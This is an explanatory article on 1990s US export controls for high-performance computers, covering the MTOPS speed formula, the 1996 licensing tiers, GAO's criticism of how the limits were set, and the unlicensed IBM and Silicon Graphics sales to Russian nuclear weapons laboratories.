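# Post-shipment verification of high-performance computers exported from the United States in the 1990s

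## Why were fast computers controlled, and what was a post-shipment check?

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of high-performance computers, meaning those fast enough to fall under its export rules, to about 50 countries it treated as military or proliferation risks, including Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel. In January 1996 the government loosened the restrictions and let manufacturers ship many of these machines to civilian buyers without asking permission first. Seventeen American computers then went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In November 1997 Congress passed a law requiring the Commerce Department to check every computer above a set speed after it arrived in one of those countries, which officials called a post-shipment verification. China, the largest buyer in the group, refused these visits until June 1998 and then accepted them only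 on its own conditions. Inspectors who got in could usually confirm where a computer was but not what it was computing.

### Licenses, exceptions and checks

Fast computers are dual-use goods, meaning that they have ordinary commercial buyers but can also serve a weapons program. Drug companies, carmakers, oil firms and weather services all used them. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* lists the uses that worried Congress, which included simulating nuclear weapon tests, producing chemical and biological weapons, and military command and control. Civilian software could also have military uses. The U.S. House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* (1999), a chapter of the Cox report on Chinese technology acquisition, cites Jeff Hollingsworth, a University of Maryland computer scientist, who thought that programs for simulating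 car crashes could be adapted to other scientific problems, such as fluid dynamics, because they model a physical system in three dimensions.

An export license is the government's permission for a particular sale. The exporter applied to the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office that kept the list of controlled goods, and the decision depended heavily on the end user (who would finally operate the machine) and the end use (what it would be used for). Under a license exception, the exporter could ship without applying if the sale met published conditions. For Russia, China and the rest of their group, the 1996 rules required a license for a mid-range computer going to a military or weapons-related end user, but not for one going to a civilian end user. The manufacturer judged which kind of end user the buyer was. *Export Controls* (1998), a review of the new rules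 by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, found that almost 96 percent of high-performance computer exports over the previous two years had shipped without a license. Some of the paperwork for these shipments gave little detail, and one company had listed the end use of several machines as "resale".

The exception also made violations harder to prove. Under the old rules, a company could send such a computer without an individual license only to Japan, so an unlicensed shipment to any other country was in itself a violation. After 1996, the House Select Committee explained, Commerce had to show that the exporter had misused the exception and knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer did military or proliferation work.

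US rules also apply to a product after its first sale. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a re-export, which may need separate US permission. Other governments had no duty to help enforce these rules, and German and British officials told GAO that they did not enforce them on unlicensed American computers.

The House Select Committee classed a December 1996 sale as a diversion, meaning a transfer to a place, user or use that nobody had authorized. A Hong Kong reseller for Sun Microsystems sold a computer to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The computer changed owners before delivery and went directly to a "Changsha Science and Technology Institute" in Hunan province in March 1997, for what the reseller described as education and research. A Commerce enforcement official asked the US embassy in Beijing about the Changsha institute. China's trade ministry first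 denied that the institute had military ties, then reported that it did not exist and that the real buyer was a company with links to the military. The computer went back to the United States in November 1997.

The government could check a buyer before licensing a sale and again after delivery. In a pre-license check, officials investigated the buyer abroad before deciding on an application. In a post-shipment verification, someone visited the site after delivery to confirm that the item was there and, as far as practical, that the owner was using it as declared. The Export Administration Act of 1979 already authorized both for licensed goods. A computer shipped under a license exception required no application, so there was no pre-license check, and a visit after delivery could be the first time any American official dealt with the buyer. Congress partly closed that gap in the 1997 law by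 also requiring exporters to give notice of planned sales.

Embassy staff made most of the visits, and special teams from Washington made the others. William Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, described the routine at a September 1998 hearing, printed as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). The Commerce Department generally asked for a visit four to eight months after a computer arrived, to give the owner time to install it. Sending one person out for six weeks to see 20 machines cost $30,000 or $40,000. According to GAO, Britain, France and Germany did the checks themselves instead of letting American officials in, and passed on the results.

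The Commerce Department issued the licenses. The Defense Department, the State Department, the Energy Department (which owns the American nuclear weapons laboratories) and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reviewed proposed sales and could object. Once the notice requirement took effect in February 1998, if an agency objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a license after all. An agency that disagreed with the decision on an application could appeal to more senior officials.

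### Why a test ban raised the demand for computing

The most serious reason for controlling computers was nuclear. For decades, weapons designers could find out whether a bomb worked by exploding one. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Russia and China all signed in September 1996, forbids nuclear explosions, though it has never entered into force. Without tests, designers have to calculate how aging affects a warhead and what happens when they alter an old one to fit a new missile.

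Simulating a nuclear explosion takes a lot of computation because the explosion is three-dimensional, and models in one or two dimensions represent it only roughly. For example, a model with 1,000 steps along each side has a million cells to compute in two dimensions and a billion in three. The House Select Committee said full three-dimensional modeling required a million MTOPS or more. MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, was the unit of computer speed in export rules. Fast machines also let scientists run a simulation many times, changing one value at a time, to see which uncertainties matter.

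Scientists test whether they can trust such a model by simulating a bomb that has already been exploded and comparing the computed result with the measured one. The more a new case differs from past tests, the less confidence they can have in the result. A country with a long record of tests can therefore use simpler models, while a country with few tests needs more detailed physics and more runs to make up for the missing measurements.

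President Clinton's budget proposal for 1999 set aside $517 million toward computers that would calculate how the materials in stockpiled weapons deteriorate and would model nuclear blasts, as an alternative to live tests, Route Fifty reported in *Energy shoots for 100 teraFLOPS by 2004* (1998). Russia wanted American machines for its own stockpile, and GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (1996) describes talks between the two governments about unclassified joint projects under a test ban.

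The Cox report included the Energy Department's estimates of how much computing power each kind of program needed. The table below gives these estimates in MTOPS, with the countries in each cell.

| | Rudimentary weapons | Intermediate weapons | Advanced and aging weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| With test data | 200–400 (US, UK, France, Russia, China) | 200–400 (US, UK, France, Russia) | 400–10,000 (US, UK, France, Russia; China if it had obtained US or Russian test codes) |
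| With some test data | 400–1,000 (no country) | 1,000–4,000 (China, India, Pakistan) | 4,000–1,000,000 (China) |
| Without test data | 400–4,000 (North Korea) | 4,000–10,000 (Israel) | over 1,000,000 (China) |

"Some test data" meant between one and six tests for each class of warhead. "Without" included designs that had only a few proof-of-concept tests, or no tests after their components had aged ten years.

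No export rule could keep countries from getting the computing power in the table's lowest cells, because an ordinary personal computer bought in 1998, with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip, rated about 408 MTOPS by GAO's reckoning. At the table's high end, a million MTOPS was roughly a hundred times the speed of the fastest American computers that China had received. The machines in dispute, between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, fell in the middle of the table, where they mattered most for countries that had conducted a few tests or none. China appears in five of the nine cells, with needs anywhere from 200 MTOPS to more than a million, because its needs depended on how much test data it had and whether it had stolen any. The House Select Committee conceded that it was unclear where in that range China's requirements lay.

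### The dispute over whether computers were a bottleneck

*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, an April 1998 Stanford University study led by Seymour Goodman, gives three premises that must all hold for computer controls to work. There must be important military problems that nobody can solve well without fast computers. Countries of concern must have the scientific and military means to work on those problems. The machines must have features that make control possible. The agencies disagreed about all three, but the argument over whether computers were a bottleneck concerned the first two.

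Commerce considered computing power secondary for many military uses. Reinsch told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that computers were not a "choke point" for weapons production. American engineers had built the tanks, aircraft, missiles and ships then in service with machines below 1,000 MTOPS, and every bomb in the US nuclear arsenal had been developed with less computing power than many office workstations could supply. He argued that above a few hundred MTOPS, software skill, manufacturing technique, experience and good test data mattered much more than speed. He added that none of the three international groups that restrict missile, nuclear, and chemical and biological technology considered computers important enough to control. He acknowledged that computing power mattered more for some uses, such as precise weather forecasting and predicting how particles spread after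 a chemical weapon bursts.

A slower computer can usually still do the same calculation, but it takes longer or gives a coarser result. The difference can be large. According to the House Select Committee, a global weather model with 75-mile resolution ran on a workstation of about 200 MTOPS, while a tactical forecast with 30-mile resolution took more than 10,000 MTOPS.

The Defense Department's list of militarily critical technologies described high-performance computing as an "enabling technology" for modern warfare and as important in developing and using weapons of mass destruction. Reinsch replied, fairly, that an enabling technology is very different from a choke point. In a second report titled *Export Controls* (1998), issued the same day as the first, GAO responded that no US law or regulation makes "choke point" the test for sales to sensitive buyers. When GAO asked Commerce for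 the research behind its position, the department could cite only a 1995 Stanford study.

Figures on American computer use gave both sides some support. Of 192 Defense Department computing applications that the House Select Committee tabulated, 61 ran on machines rated below 2,000 MTOPS and 99 on machines rated above 10,000. But researchers with access to a faster machine tend to use it, so these figures are weak evidence of the speed an application requires, and even weaker evidence about China or India.

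An Energy Department study, finished in June 1998 at the request of a House committee, came closest to answering the question for particular countries. According to GAO's summary, the study found that fast computers would have their greatest potential effect on China's nuclear program, particularly under a test ban. Russia would gain less because it had already done so much testing, although computers could add to its confidence that its stockpile still worked. A country new to nuclear weapons would probably build only simple ones, for which personal computers were adequate. India and Pakistan, which had both held tests that May, might now make better use of machines between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS.

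That last finding is consistent with the rule that more test data means less need for computing. Test data lowers the computing speed required for a given level of confidence, but scientists also need it to check their simulations. Without that check, a fast computer mostly produces numbers that nobody can trust.

Commerce told GAO that people inside the Energy Department disagreed about how much computers contributed to foreign nuclear programs. GAO replied that it had found no dissent in the official study. No comparable study existed for missiles or for chemical, biological and conventional weapons. Defense had begun one early in 1998 but had not finished it by September. Officials also had no information on how specific countries would use the computers.

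Much of the disagreement came from comparing different rows of the table. Reinsch's best evidence was the American arsenal, which the United States developed with more than a thousand nuclear tests. That case belongs in the top row, where even the Energy Department's figures start at a few hundred MTOPS. It is weak evidence about a country with a short test record that has agreed to stop testing, which was the department's concern. But the department's largest figures are also weak support for controlling a 3,000-MTOPS server. The House Select Committee judged it almost certain that China would use American computers for nuclear weapons work, yet it also wrote that machines of 2,000 MTOPS were not necessary to design a warhead, and that it was unclear exactly how useful machines in the 2,000 to 10,000 range were.

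The question was still open in February 2000. The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked what would happen if export controls were lifted on computers between 2,000 and 40,000 MTOPS. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Response to Senate Armed Services Committee Request for Information* (2000) reexamined how much speed weapons-design software needs and which machines, from desktop PCs to the largest supercomputers, were both useful for the work and possible to control.

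## How was speed rated, and how were the 1996 limits chosen?

The rules set every limit in MTOPS, and a computer's MTOPS rating was calculated with a formula rather than measured by running a program. The United States and its allies adopted the formula, called composite theoretical performance, in June 1990 through CoCom, the committee that coordinated their restrictions on exports to the Eastern bloc. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), the Stanford University study behind the 1996 limits, says CoCom's members left software out of the formula because they did not want a control on hardware to depend on a test whose result changed with the program. They also wanted a method that was easy to use on many different designs.

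### The MTOPS formula

*Category 4*, the computer chapter of the US export regulations, gives the calculation in three steps. The first finds a rate, R, for each processor, in millions of operations per second. For floating-point numbers, the format that most scientific programs use, R is 1 divided by the time in microseconds that an addition or a multiplication takes, whichever is faster. Many processors work like an assembly line and finish one operation per clock tick, so R equals the clock speed in megahertz. Additions of whole numbers count for a third as much. A processor that does two identical operations per tick has twice the rate, and one that does an addition and a multiplication in the same tick counts as two processors.

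The second step adjusts for word length, the number of binary digits (bits) in each number the processor works on. The exporter multiplies R by a factor L to get the processor's theoretical performance, TP:

TP = R × L, where L = 1/3 + (word length ÷ 96)

L is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers. If a processor handles several lengths or both kinds of arithmetic, the highest result counts.

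The third step adds up the processors, starting with the fastest:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + C₃ × TP₃ + …

The first processor counts in full. Each later one counts for less, by a weight C that depends on how the processors exchange data.

| Arrangement | Weight C for each added processor |
|---|---|
| Shared memory | 0.75 |
| Separate memory, 2nd to 32nd processor | 0.75 × k |
| Separate memory, 33rd to 64th | 0.60 × k |
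| Separate memory, 65th to 256th | 0.45 × k |
| Separate memory, beyond the 256th | 0.30 × k |

Here k is the data rate of the processor's connections in megabytes per second, divided by 20 and capped at 1. For processors faster than 50 MTOPS, the formula omits k for the second through twelfth processors.

The 350-megahertz Pentium II computer illustrates the first two steps. GAO gave its exact rating as 408.33 MTOPS but did not show the calculation. The formula gives the same figure if the chip completes one floating-point operation per tick on 80-bit numbers, the length its floating-point unit uses internally. R is then 350 and L is 1/3 + 80/96 = 7/6, so the rating is 350 × 7/6 = 408.33.

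A hypothetical server in which several of these chips share one memory illustrates the third step. With four chips, its rating is 408.33 × (1 + 3 × 0.75), or 1,327 MTOPS. With six, the rating is 1,940, and with seven it is 2,246, which is above the 2,000-MTOPS threshold at which the 1996 controls began for Russia and China. The server would need 23 chips to exceed 7,000 MTOPS.

The rating of a 64-chip computer depends heavily on how its chips are connected. It is 19,702 MTOPS with shared memory, 17,742 with separate memories and fast links, and 10,760 if each chip's links carry only 10 megabytes a second. The formula does not combine the ratings of 64 ordinary PCs connected through an office network, so each PC stays at 408.

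The rating is a theoretical maximum. GAO noted that a higher rating meant greater raw speed in principle but did not measure how a machine would perform on a given program. Goodman and colleagues noted that the formula left out factors such as memory size, the speed of exchange with outside devices, and reliability. In one NASA trial, slightly over half the programs in a standard test set were too big to run on any of the workstations available. Two computers with the same rating could also suit different work. One with slow links between processors might do well on thousands of independent calculations but badly on a weather forecast, where processors must constantly exchange results.

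Better software could make up for a difference of tens of percent between two ratings, so a machine at 1,900 MTOPS differed little in practice from one at 2,100. But a rough number was adequate for export officials, who needed a quick way to pick out the sales that deserved a closer look. The government kept the measure until 2006. By then, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), it was hard to calculate and had significant shortcomings in ranking computers.

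### The January 1996 rules

The limits had already risen once under President Clinton. In 1991 the United States and Japan, the two main suppliers, had agreed to require security safeguards on computers rated at 195 MTOPS or more. When Clinton visited Silicon Valley early in 1993, an employee of the computer maker Silicon Graphics pointed out to him that the company's workstations now exceeded the official threshold for a supercomputer. The administration wanted to raise the threshold to 2,000 MTOPS but agreed with Japan on 1,500, which took effect in February 1994. A year later officials began another review, and Clinton announced the result in October 1995.

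The new rules, in force from January 1996, divided the world into four tiers. The table follows GAO's summary.

| Tier | Countries | When a license was needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | Never |
| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea, much of Southeast Asia, Poland and South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and the rest of the Middle East outside Tier 4 | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or proliferation end users; above 7,000 for all others |
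| 4 | Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan and Syria | For practically any computer, with denial expected |

Officials assigned countries to tiers by six criteria: weapons programs and regional threats, membership in nonproliferation agreements, the quality of the country's own export controls, relations with the United States, UN sanctions, and past licensing decisions. The government could also demand safeguards at the buyer's site for computers rated above 10,000 MTOPS in Tier 3 or above 20,000 in Tier 2.

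For computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS going to Tier 3 countries, whether a sale needed a license depended on the exporter's judgment of the buyer. A company selling a 3,000-MTOPS server to a Chinese research institute had to find out whether the institute did military or weapons work. It also had to record the date, the end use, and the name and address of the end user and every intermediary. The Commerce Department published a list of warning signs and urged companies to ask when in doubt. GAO reported that some government and industry officials thought companies lacked the information to tell military from civilian buyers in some of these countries, especially China. Sometimes only the US government had that information, and it did not see these sales in advance until the notice requirement took effect in 1998.

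Under a separate rule, the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, the government could block the export of a computer of any speed, even one below the 2,000-MTOPS threshold, if it was going to a nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons program.

### The Stanford study

The Commerce and Defense departments commissioned the Stanford study in 1995 to help choose the new limits. Goodman and colleagues had about three months, from late April to late July. They looked for a range of speeds within which a limit could work. The bottom of the range was the speed of the fastest computer that governments could not realistically keep from a determined buyer. A lower limit would burden manufacturers without stopping such buyers. The top was the speed needed for the least demanding military task that this computer could not do, because a higher limit would allow exports of computers capable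 of that task.

To find the bottom, they judged how "controllable" different computers were by six qualities:

- Size: a small machine is easy to move and needs no special room or cooling.
- Age: owners replace and resell old machines, and the manufacturer loses track of them. One vendor reported that customers removed half of its systems within four years.
- Scalability: an owner who can add processors without the manufacturer's help can turn a permitted machine into a restricted one.
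- Numbers: companies' estimates of the point at which tracking became difficult ran from about 200 installed machines to several thousand.
- Sales channels: a manufacturer that sells through dealers may not know which customer has which machine.
- Entry price: below about half a million dollars, many universities and corporate departments could buy a system from their own budgets.

(GAO's later summary of these factors has computing power in place of age.)

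On this basis Goodman and colleagues put the line at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. The machines that defined it were the Cray CS6400 and the Silicon Graphics Challenge series, which manufacturers sold partly through third parties. Several thousand Challenge cabinets were already in use. Both companies were confident that they knew where nearly every cabinet was, but they could not know how many processors an owner had added since delivery. For these models, "uncontrollable" therefore meant mainly that nobody could be sure how fast a given machine had become.

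Goodman and colleagues expected the line to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The government and GAO usually gave the first forecast as 7,000 by 1997. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a computer became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped, once many had been sold and a second-hand market had formed. The near-term forecast therefore took little guesswork about technology, because the machines that would set the line in 1997 were already coming onto the market in 1995. The two-year figure was a judgment, and they conceded that one year might be closer for some models.

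For the top of the range, researchers reviewed about 700 Defense Department computing projects and interviewed some of the people who ran them. They asked for the least computing power that would do the job. The scientists were used to asking for more, and their answers were somewhat subjective. One group of uses, including radar image processing and acoustic sensor development, started at around 7,000 MTOPS. Another, including military weather prediction, started at around 10,000.

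They then compared four possible limits. One between 4,200 and 5,000 MTOPS would control everything that could still be controlled, but it would be obsolete within a year or two. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 would last through 1996 and give up control over very few additional military uses. They saw "little compelling reason" to set the limit between 7,000 and 10,000, and thought that one between 10,000 and 15,000 would do significant and, for the moment, unnecessary harm to security.

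The government's 7,000-MTOPS limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 is at the top of the second option. The 2,000-MTOPS limit for military buyers matches none of the options and is less than half the level the study had already called uncontrollable. GAO found that officials could neither explain nor document how they had arrived at the military limit. One possible reason is the study's suggestion that a low limit might still be useful as a trigger for closer review of individual sales. Through a license requirement, the government can learn that a weapons institute is trying to buy a computer, even if it cannot stop the institute from getting one elsewhere.

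### GAO's criticism and the replies

GAO reviewed the decision at the request of Senator Thad Cochran and published its findings in September 1998. Harold Johnson, who presented the findings to a subcommittee of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, said GAO had evaluated how officials made the decision and whether they had adequate information. GAO did not try to determine what the limits should have been.

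GAO concluded that Goodman and colleagues had presented no empirical evidence that computers below 7,000 MTOPS were, or soon would be, uncontrollable. They presumed that some American machines would leak to countries of concern and asserted that preventing this had become too expensive, without estimating the cost. Their thresholds were also vague, ranging from 200 machines to several thousand. The criticism is largely fair. The study contained facts about particular models, their prices and how companies sold them, but little evidence of how often such machines reached forbidden buyers. Goodman and colleagues complained of a lack of "concrete, reliable data" and asked the government to collect more.

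More seriously, the study discussed only American military uses of fast computers, although the two departments had asked for an assessment of what countries of concern could do with them. Goodman told GAO that the US government did not systematically collect the information needed. The government raised the limits without such an assessment. A former Defense Department official responsible for counterproliferation policy said the department did not do a threat assessment because nobody had asked for one. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had already gathered information on how other countries could use such machines for nuclear weapons, but Commerce said this information played no part in the decision.

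That omission mattered for China. Goodman and colleagues wrote that nuclear weapons could no longer justify export controls on computers, because the computing power needed to design a bomb that would explode could no longer be controlled. They thought potential adversaries would be less interested in the work that still needed powerful computers, such as simulating explosions in place of tests. Less than a year after the study appeared, China signed the test ban treaty, which gave it a reason to do that work. The Energy Department did not finish its study of foreign nuclear programs until two and a half years after the new limits took effect.

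GAO also examined foreign availability, which under US law meant that buyers could get comparable goods outside the United States, without restriction and in large enough quantities to make American controls pointless. It found little foreign availability for Tier 3 countries. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad, and US exporters could not name any Tier 3 sale they had lost to a foreign competitor. Of the three Japanese companies that competed worldwide, two reported no sales to Tier 3 and the third gave no usable figures. One German company had made several sales there. China's own computers ran at about 2,500 MTOPS and India's at about 2,000. China had also announced a 13,000 MTOPS computer, but US officials could not confirm it. An Energy Department official said that Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS.

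The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept and that the real issue was worldwide availability. It said the President had acted because computers were changing quickly, widely available and hard to control, and had only limited national security uses. GAO pointed out that Commerce's own annual report, published that March, called setting limits above foreign availability "the key to effective export controls". Commerce then offered different wording that referred to items widely available throughout the world.

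Commerce had a point, despite its awkward change of wording. The computers that the Stanford study called uncontrollable were American, and a buyer might get them from a dealer or second-hand in a third country. Low Japanese and German sales to Tier 3 do not show that this route was closed. The German and British governments made it easier to use by refusing to enforce US re-export rules. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which otherwise agreed with GAO, added that the United States helped create foreign availability by transferring computers and parts. But Commerce could not show how often buyers used the route. It said that tens of thousands or even millions of such computers were in use around the world, but supplied no evidence for the higher figure when GAO asked.

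The Defense Department objected that the Stanford study was only one of many sources and that the department had "considered" the security risks in 1995. GAO replied that it had reviewed all four sources that officials identified. Only the Stanford study came up consistently in announcements, briefings and testimony, and the slides that the department showed a House committee in October 1995 drew almost entirely on it. The department had identified how the American military used fast computers, but it had no new documents to show that it had studied what China or India would do with them. GAO's view of the process was also incomplete, because the National Security Council refused to give it the data and analyses that the agencies had used to reach the final decision.

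### Licenses and exports after the change

The number of export licenses dropped quickly. In fiscal year 1995, companies filed 459 applications to export high-performance computers, and the Commerce Department approved 395. In fiscal 1997, they filed 125, and the department approved 42. Meanwhile, exports grew. According to GAO, manufacturers shipped 3,967 high-performance computers abroad from January 1996 through September 1997, with 2,862 going to Tier 1, 885 to Tier 2 and 220 to Tier 3. About 92 percent were rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS.

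GAO cautioned that causes other than the new rules may have contributed to these figures, and it did not check Commerce's data for completeness or accuracy. Computers were also getting faster, so more ordinary business machines passed 2,000 MTOPS each year. Most of the licenses that were no longer required had been for exports to allies. In fiscal 1995, 231 of the 301 machines licensed for export were bound for countries that became Tier 1, and only 25 for countries that became Tier 3. The fall in licenses therefore does not by itself show that the government had stopped watching Russia and China.

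The figures for Tier 3 itself say more about oversight:

| Country | Machines, January 1996 to September 1997 | With an individual license |
|---|---|---|
| China | 77 | 0 |
| Israel | 48 | 18 |
| Russia | 28 | 1 |
| India | 19 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 13 | 1 |
| Other Tier 3 | 35 | not given |

So exporters shipped at least 165 machines to these five countries on their own judgment of the buyers. Most of the machines had modest speed ratings. China's 77 averaged about 3,100 MTOPS, and only one computer rated above 13,000 MTOPS went to a Tier 3 country.

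The total also gives a rough check on the claim that such machines were too numerous to track. Worldwide exports were nearly 4,000, around the number at which companies told Goodman and colleagues that tracking became difficult. The 220 in Tier 3 were near the lowest estimate. The comparison is loose because the companies were describing their own installed machines and the export count leaves out sales within the United States. Still, tracking the machines that companies had knowingly sold to Tier 3 was a much smaller job than tracking every fast computer that might be resold there.

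Hong Kong was an obvious place for such resales. It bought 82 machines in the same period, more than China did. As a Tier 2 destination, it could receive computers up to 10,000 MTOPS without a license, even for military users. When GAO presented the two totals together, the State Department objected that US law treated Hong Kong as a separate territory for trade. GAO kept the combined figure, arguing that the figure showed the risk if Hong Kong's export controls lost their independence after its return to China in 1997.

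## How did American computers reach Russian nuclear weapons laboratories?

The 1996 rules let manufacturers decide for themselves whether a Russian buyer was civilian. By the end of that year, 20 American computers had been shipped without a license to the two laboratories that design Russia's nuclear weapons, and another followed in February 1997. Of the 21 computers, Silicon Graphics sold four and IBM's Moscow subsidiary sold 17. The US government learned of the sales in January 1997, when the Russian minister in charge of the laboratories announced them at a press conference.

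Soviet scientists developed their first atomic bomb in the late 1940s at Arzamas-16, in the closed city of Sarov. Chelyabinsk-70, in Snezhinsk, opened in 1955 as a backup laboratory. In the 1990s both belonged to Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, under Viktor Mikhailov.

### The license applications

Two American companies first tried to sell computers to the laboratories openly. Convex, a subsidiary of Hewlett-Packard, applied for three export licenses in November 1995. IBM applied for one in February 1996, according to a Justice Department statement reprinted in the USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998), though GAO dated both companies' applications to the fall of 1995. The figures below come from *U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs* by the Wisconsin Project, a Washington research group that tracks the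 spread of nuclear weapons.

| Applicant | Laboratory | Speed (MTOPS) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | Chelyabinsk-70 | 4,564 | $3.8 million |
| Convex | Arzamas-16 | 1,870 | $2.6 million |
| Convex | Arzamas-16 | 1,630 | $1.5 million |
| IBM | Arzamas-16 | 780 | not given |

The stated uses were environmental modeling and nuclear safety. IBM's machine was well below the 2,000-MTOPS threshold. The company probably applied for a license because a separate rule on weapons programs required one, whatever the computer's speed, when the exporter knew it would be used for nuclear weapons work. American officials worried that the laboratory could raise the machine's speed to 7,000 MTOPS or more by adding processors.

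IBM planned to ship from Germany, so it also needed German permission. In May 1996 the German government told the company it would not approve the sale. The same month, Convex withdrew its two applications for Arzamas-16 and changed the destination of its fastest machine from Chelyabinsk-70 to a ministry institute in Moscow. A Convex spokesman told the Wisconsin Project that the company was ready to adopt a security plan to prevent misuse.

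Mikhailov then made approval much harder. Early that summer he wrote to the US energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, complaining about the export restrictions and asking for talks about a far larger machine, the Convex SPP 2000. Convex had not applied to export it. O'Leary asked what Russia would do with that computer and with the ones already under review. According to the Wisconsin Project, Mikhailov answered on September 9 that the SPP 2000 would "confirm the reliability" of the Russian arsenal and that the other machines would do civilian work at the weapons laboratories. GAO, using the manufacturer's figures, rated the SPP 2000 at about 34,500 MTOPS in September 1996 and at 22,275 the following April. Even the lower figure was six times the speed of any computer GAO thought the Russian laboratories were likely to have.

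The request fell outside American policy because it included the word "reliability." A reliable warhead explodes with its intended force, while a safe one does not explode by accident. The United States was willing to discuss joint work on the safety and security of Russian warheads, but only if the work was unclassified and did not improve their performance. Los Alamos, one of the American weapons laboratories, treated performance and reliability as essentially the same thing.

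Mikhailov's assurance about the smaller machines left unresolved how anyone would detect it if a weapons laboratory bought a computer to model pollution and its scientists then used it for warheads. GAO later raised this problem with Congress and noted that the government had a better chance of devising safeguards if the exporter applied for a license.

The applications reached the White House in mid-October 1996. A senior official told the Wisconsin Project that the Defense, Energy and State departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had voted to deny the Convex sale. Only Defense and Energy had voted against IBM's. The Commerce Department took no position on either. After the meeting, Commerce returned the applications "without action", neither approving nor denying them. The companies could not ship if a license was required, but they could apply again.

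Commerce told the companies that it lacked information about how the laboratories would use the computers. In December, the State Department told the Russian ministry that the sales were inconsistent with US export policy. The difference between these reasons mattered to the buyer because Russia could have supplied more information but could not have changed the laboratories' purpose.

### The sales without a license

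By the time Commerce returned the applications, both laboratories already had American computers on site or on the way.

| Computers | Laboratory | Shipped | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Silicon Graphics Challenge L servers | Chelyabinsk-70 | September 1996 | $650,000 |
| 16 IBM RS/6000 Model 7013-591 | Arzamas-16 | October 1996 | about $1.5 million |
| 1 IBM RS/6000 Model 9076-308 | Arzamas-16 | February 1997 | about $600,000 |

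Silicon Graphics sold servers through a Moscow distributor, a Canadian firm called Catalyst Silicon Solutions. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* describes a memorandum that Silicon Graphics sent to the Commerce Department on January 15, 1997. Two of the servers had eight processors and two had four, and the owner could add more. Silicon Graphics maintained that the servers were exempt from licensing and said it had sold them on the understanding that the buyer would model water pollution from radioactive substances. Bill Kelly, a vice president at Silicon Graphics, told the Wisconsin Project that the company had also shipped upgrades in early January.

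The IBM sales involved much more concealment. According to the Justice Department, IBM East Europe/Asia, the Moscow subsidiary, had been negotiating since early 1995 with Jet InfoSystems, a Russian company acting for Arzamas-16. The subsidiary knew the laboratory did nuclear weapons research. Around May 1996, the month of the German refusal, it began separate talks with Ofort, an affiliate of Jet, about a network of RS/6000 computers joined by a high-speed switch. It also arranged for Arzamas-16 employees to visit a Japanese government facility to see such a network running.

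In September the subsidiary sold Ofort 16 computers and two switches, knowing they would go to Arzamas-16. IBM shipped them from a European plant to a freight forwarder in the Netherlands, and trucks took them to the laboratory in early October. One of the subsidiary's employees helped install them in November. Ofort ordered the 17th computer that month, from the same 9076 series as the one in IBM's license application. It left the Netherlands by truck in February 1997. By then Mikhailov had told reporters about the earlier purchases, and Commerce had refused to clear the application.

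The subsidiary told IBM headquarters that the machines were for oil field research, according to court papers cited in Miller's *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (1998). Ofort's cover story was that the end user was Pangea, a Russian software firm, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Seek Compromise Over Disputed Computers*, which drew on the New York Times. Jet partly owned both Ofort and Pangea.

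Amanda DeBusk, who was in charge of export enforcement at Commerce, said the subsidiary had hidden the sales because it had been turned down for a license. Only the German refusal in May fits the dates, because Commerce did not give IBM its own answer until mid-October, after the trucks had left with the 16 computers.

### The minister's announcement and the number of machines

Mikhailov held his press conference on January 13, 1997. Diamond (1997), in *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs*, wrote that the minister publicized the purchases deliberately, while Outlook India's *Access Denied* said he set off the dispute unwittingly. He did have a complaint, as Russian officials said that American negotiators had promised Russia access to computers if it signed the test ban treaty. The State Department denied that anyone had made such a commitment and said it had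 offered only unclassified scientific exchanges. An official at an American weapons laboratory had told GAO that the joint projects under discussion did not require exporting any fast computers.

Gary Milhollin, the Wisconsin Project's director, told Congress that Mikhailov's announcement had "shocked the United States government" (Wisconsin Project, 1997). American officials could not say how an IBM machine had reached Arzamas-16, and IBM's Washington office said it knew nothing of such a sale. Both sellers had treated their exports as needing no license, so the government had no chance to review them.

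The number of IBM machines in public accounts rose from one to 17 over the next 18 months. Mikhailov spoke of a single IBM system, so the first reports counted five American supercomputers in Russia; the other four were from Silicon Graphics. In October 1997 the New York Times reported that Arzamas-16 had 16 IBM computers. At about the same time, the Arms Control Association counted two IBM systems, one with 16 processors and another of a different type. The Justice Department's July 1998 account explains all these figures. The 16 RS/6000s formed one network, so they could be counted as one computer or as 16. The machine shipped in February 1997 was the 17th, and the subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts.

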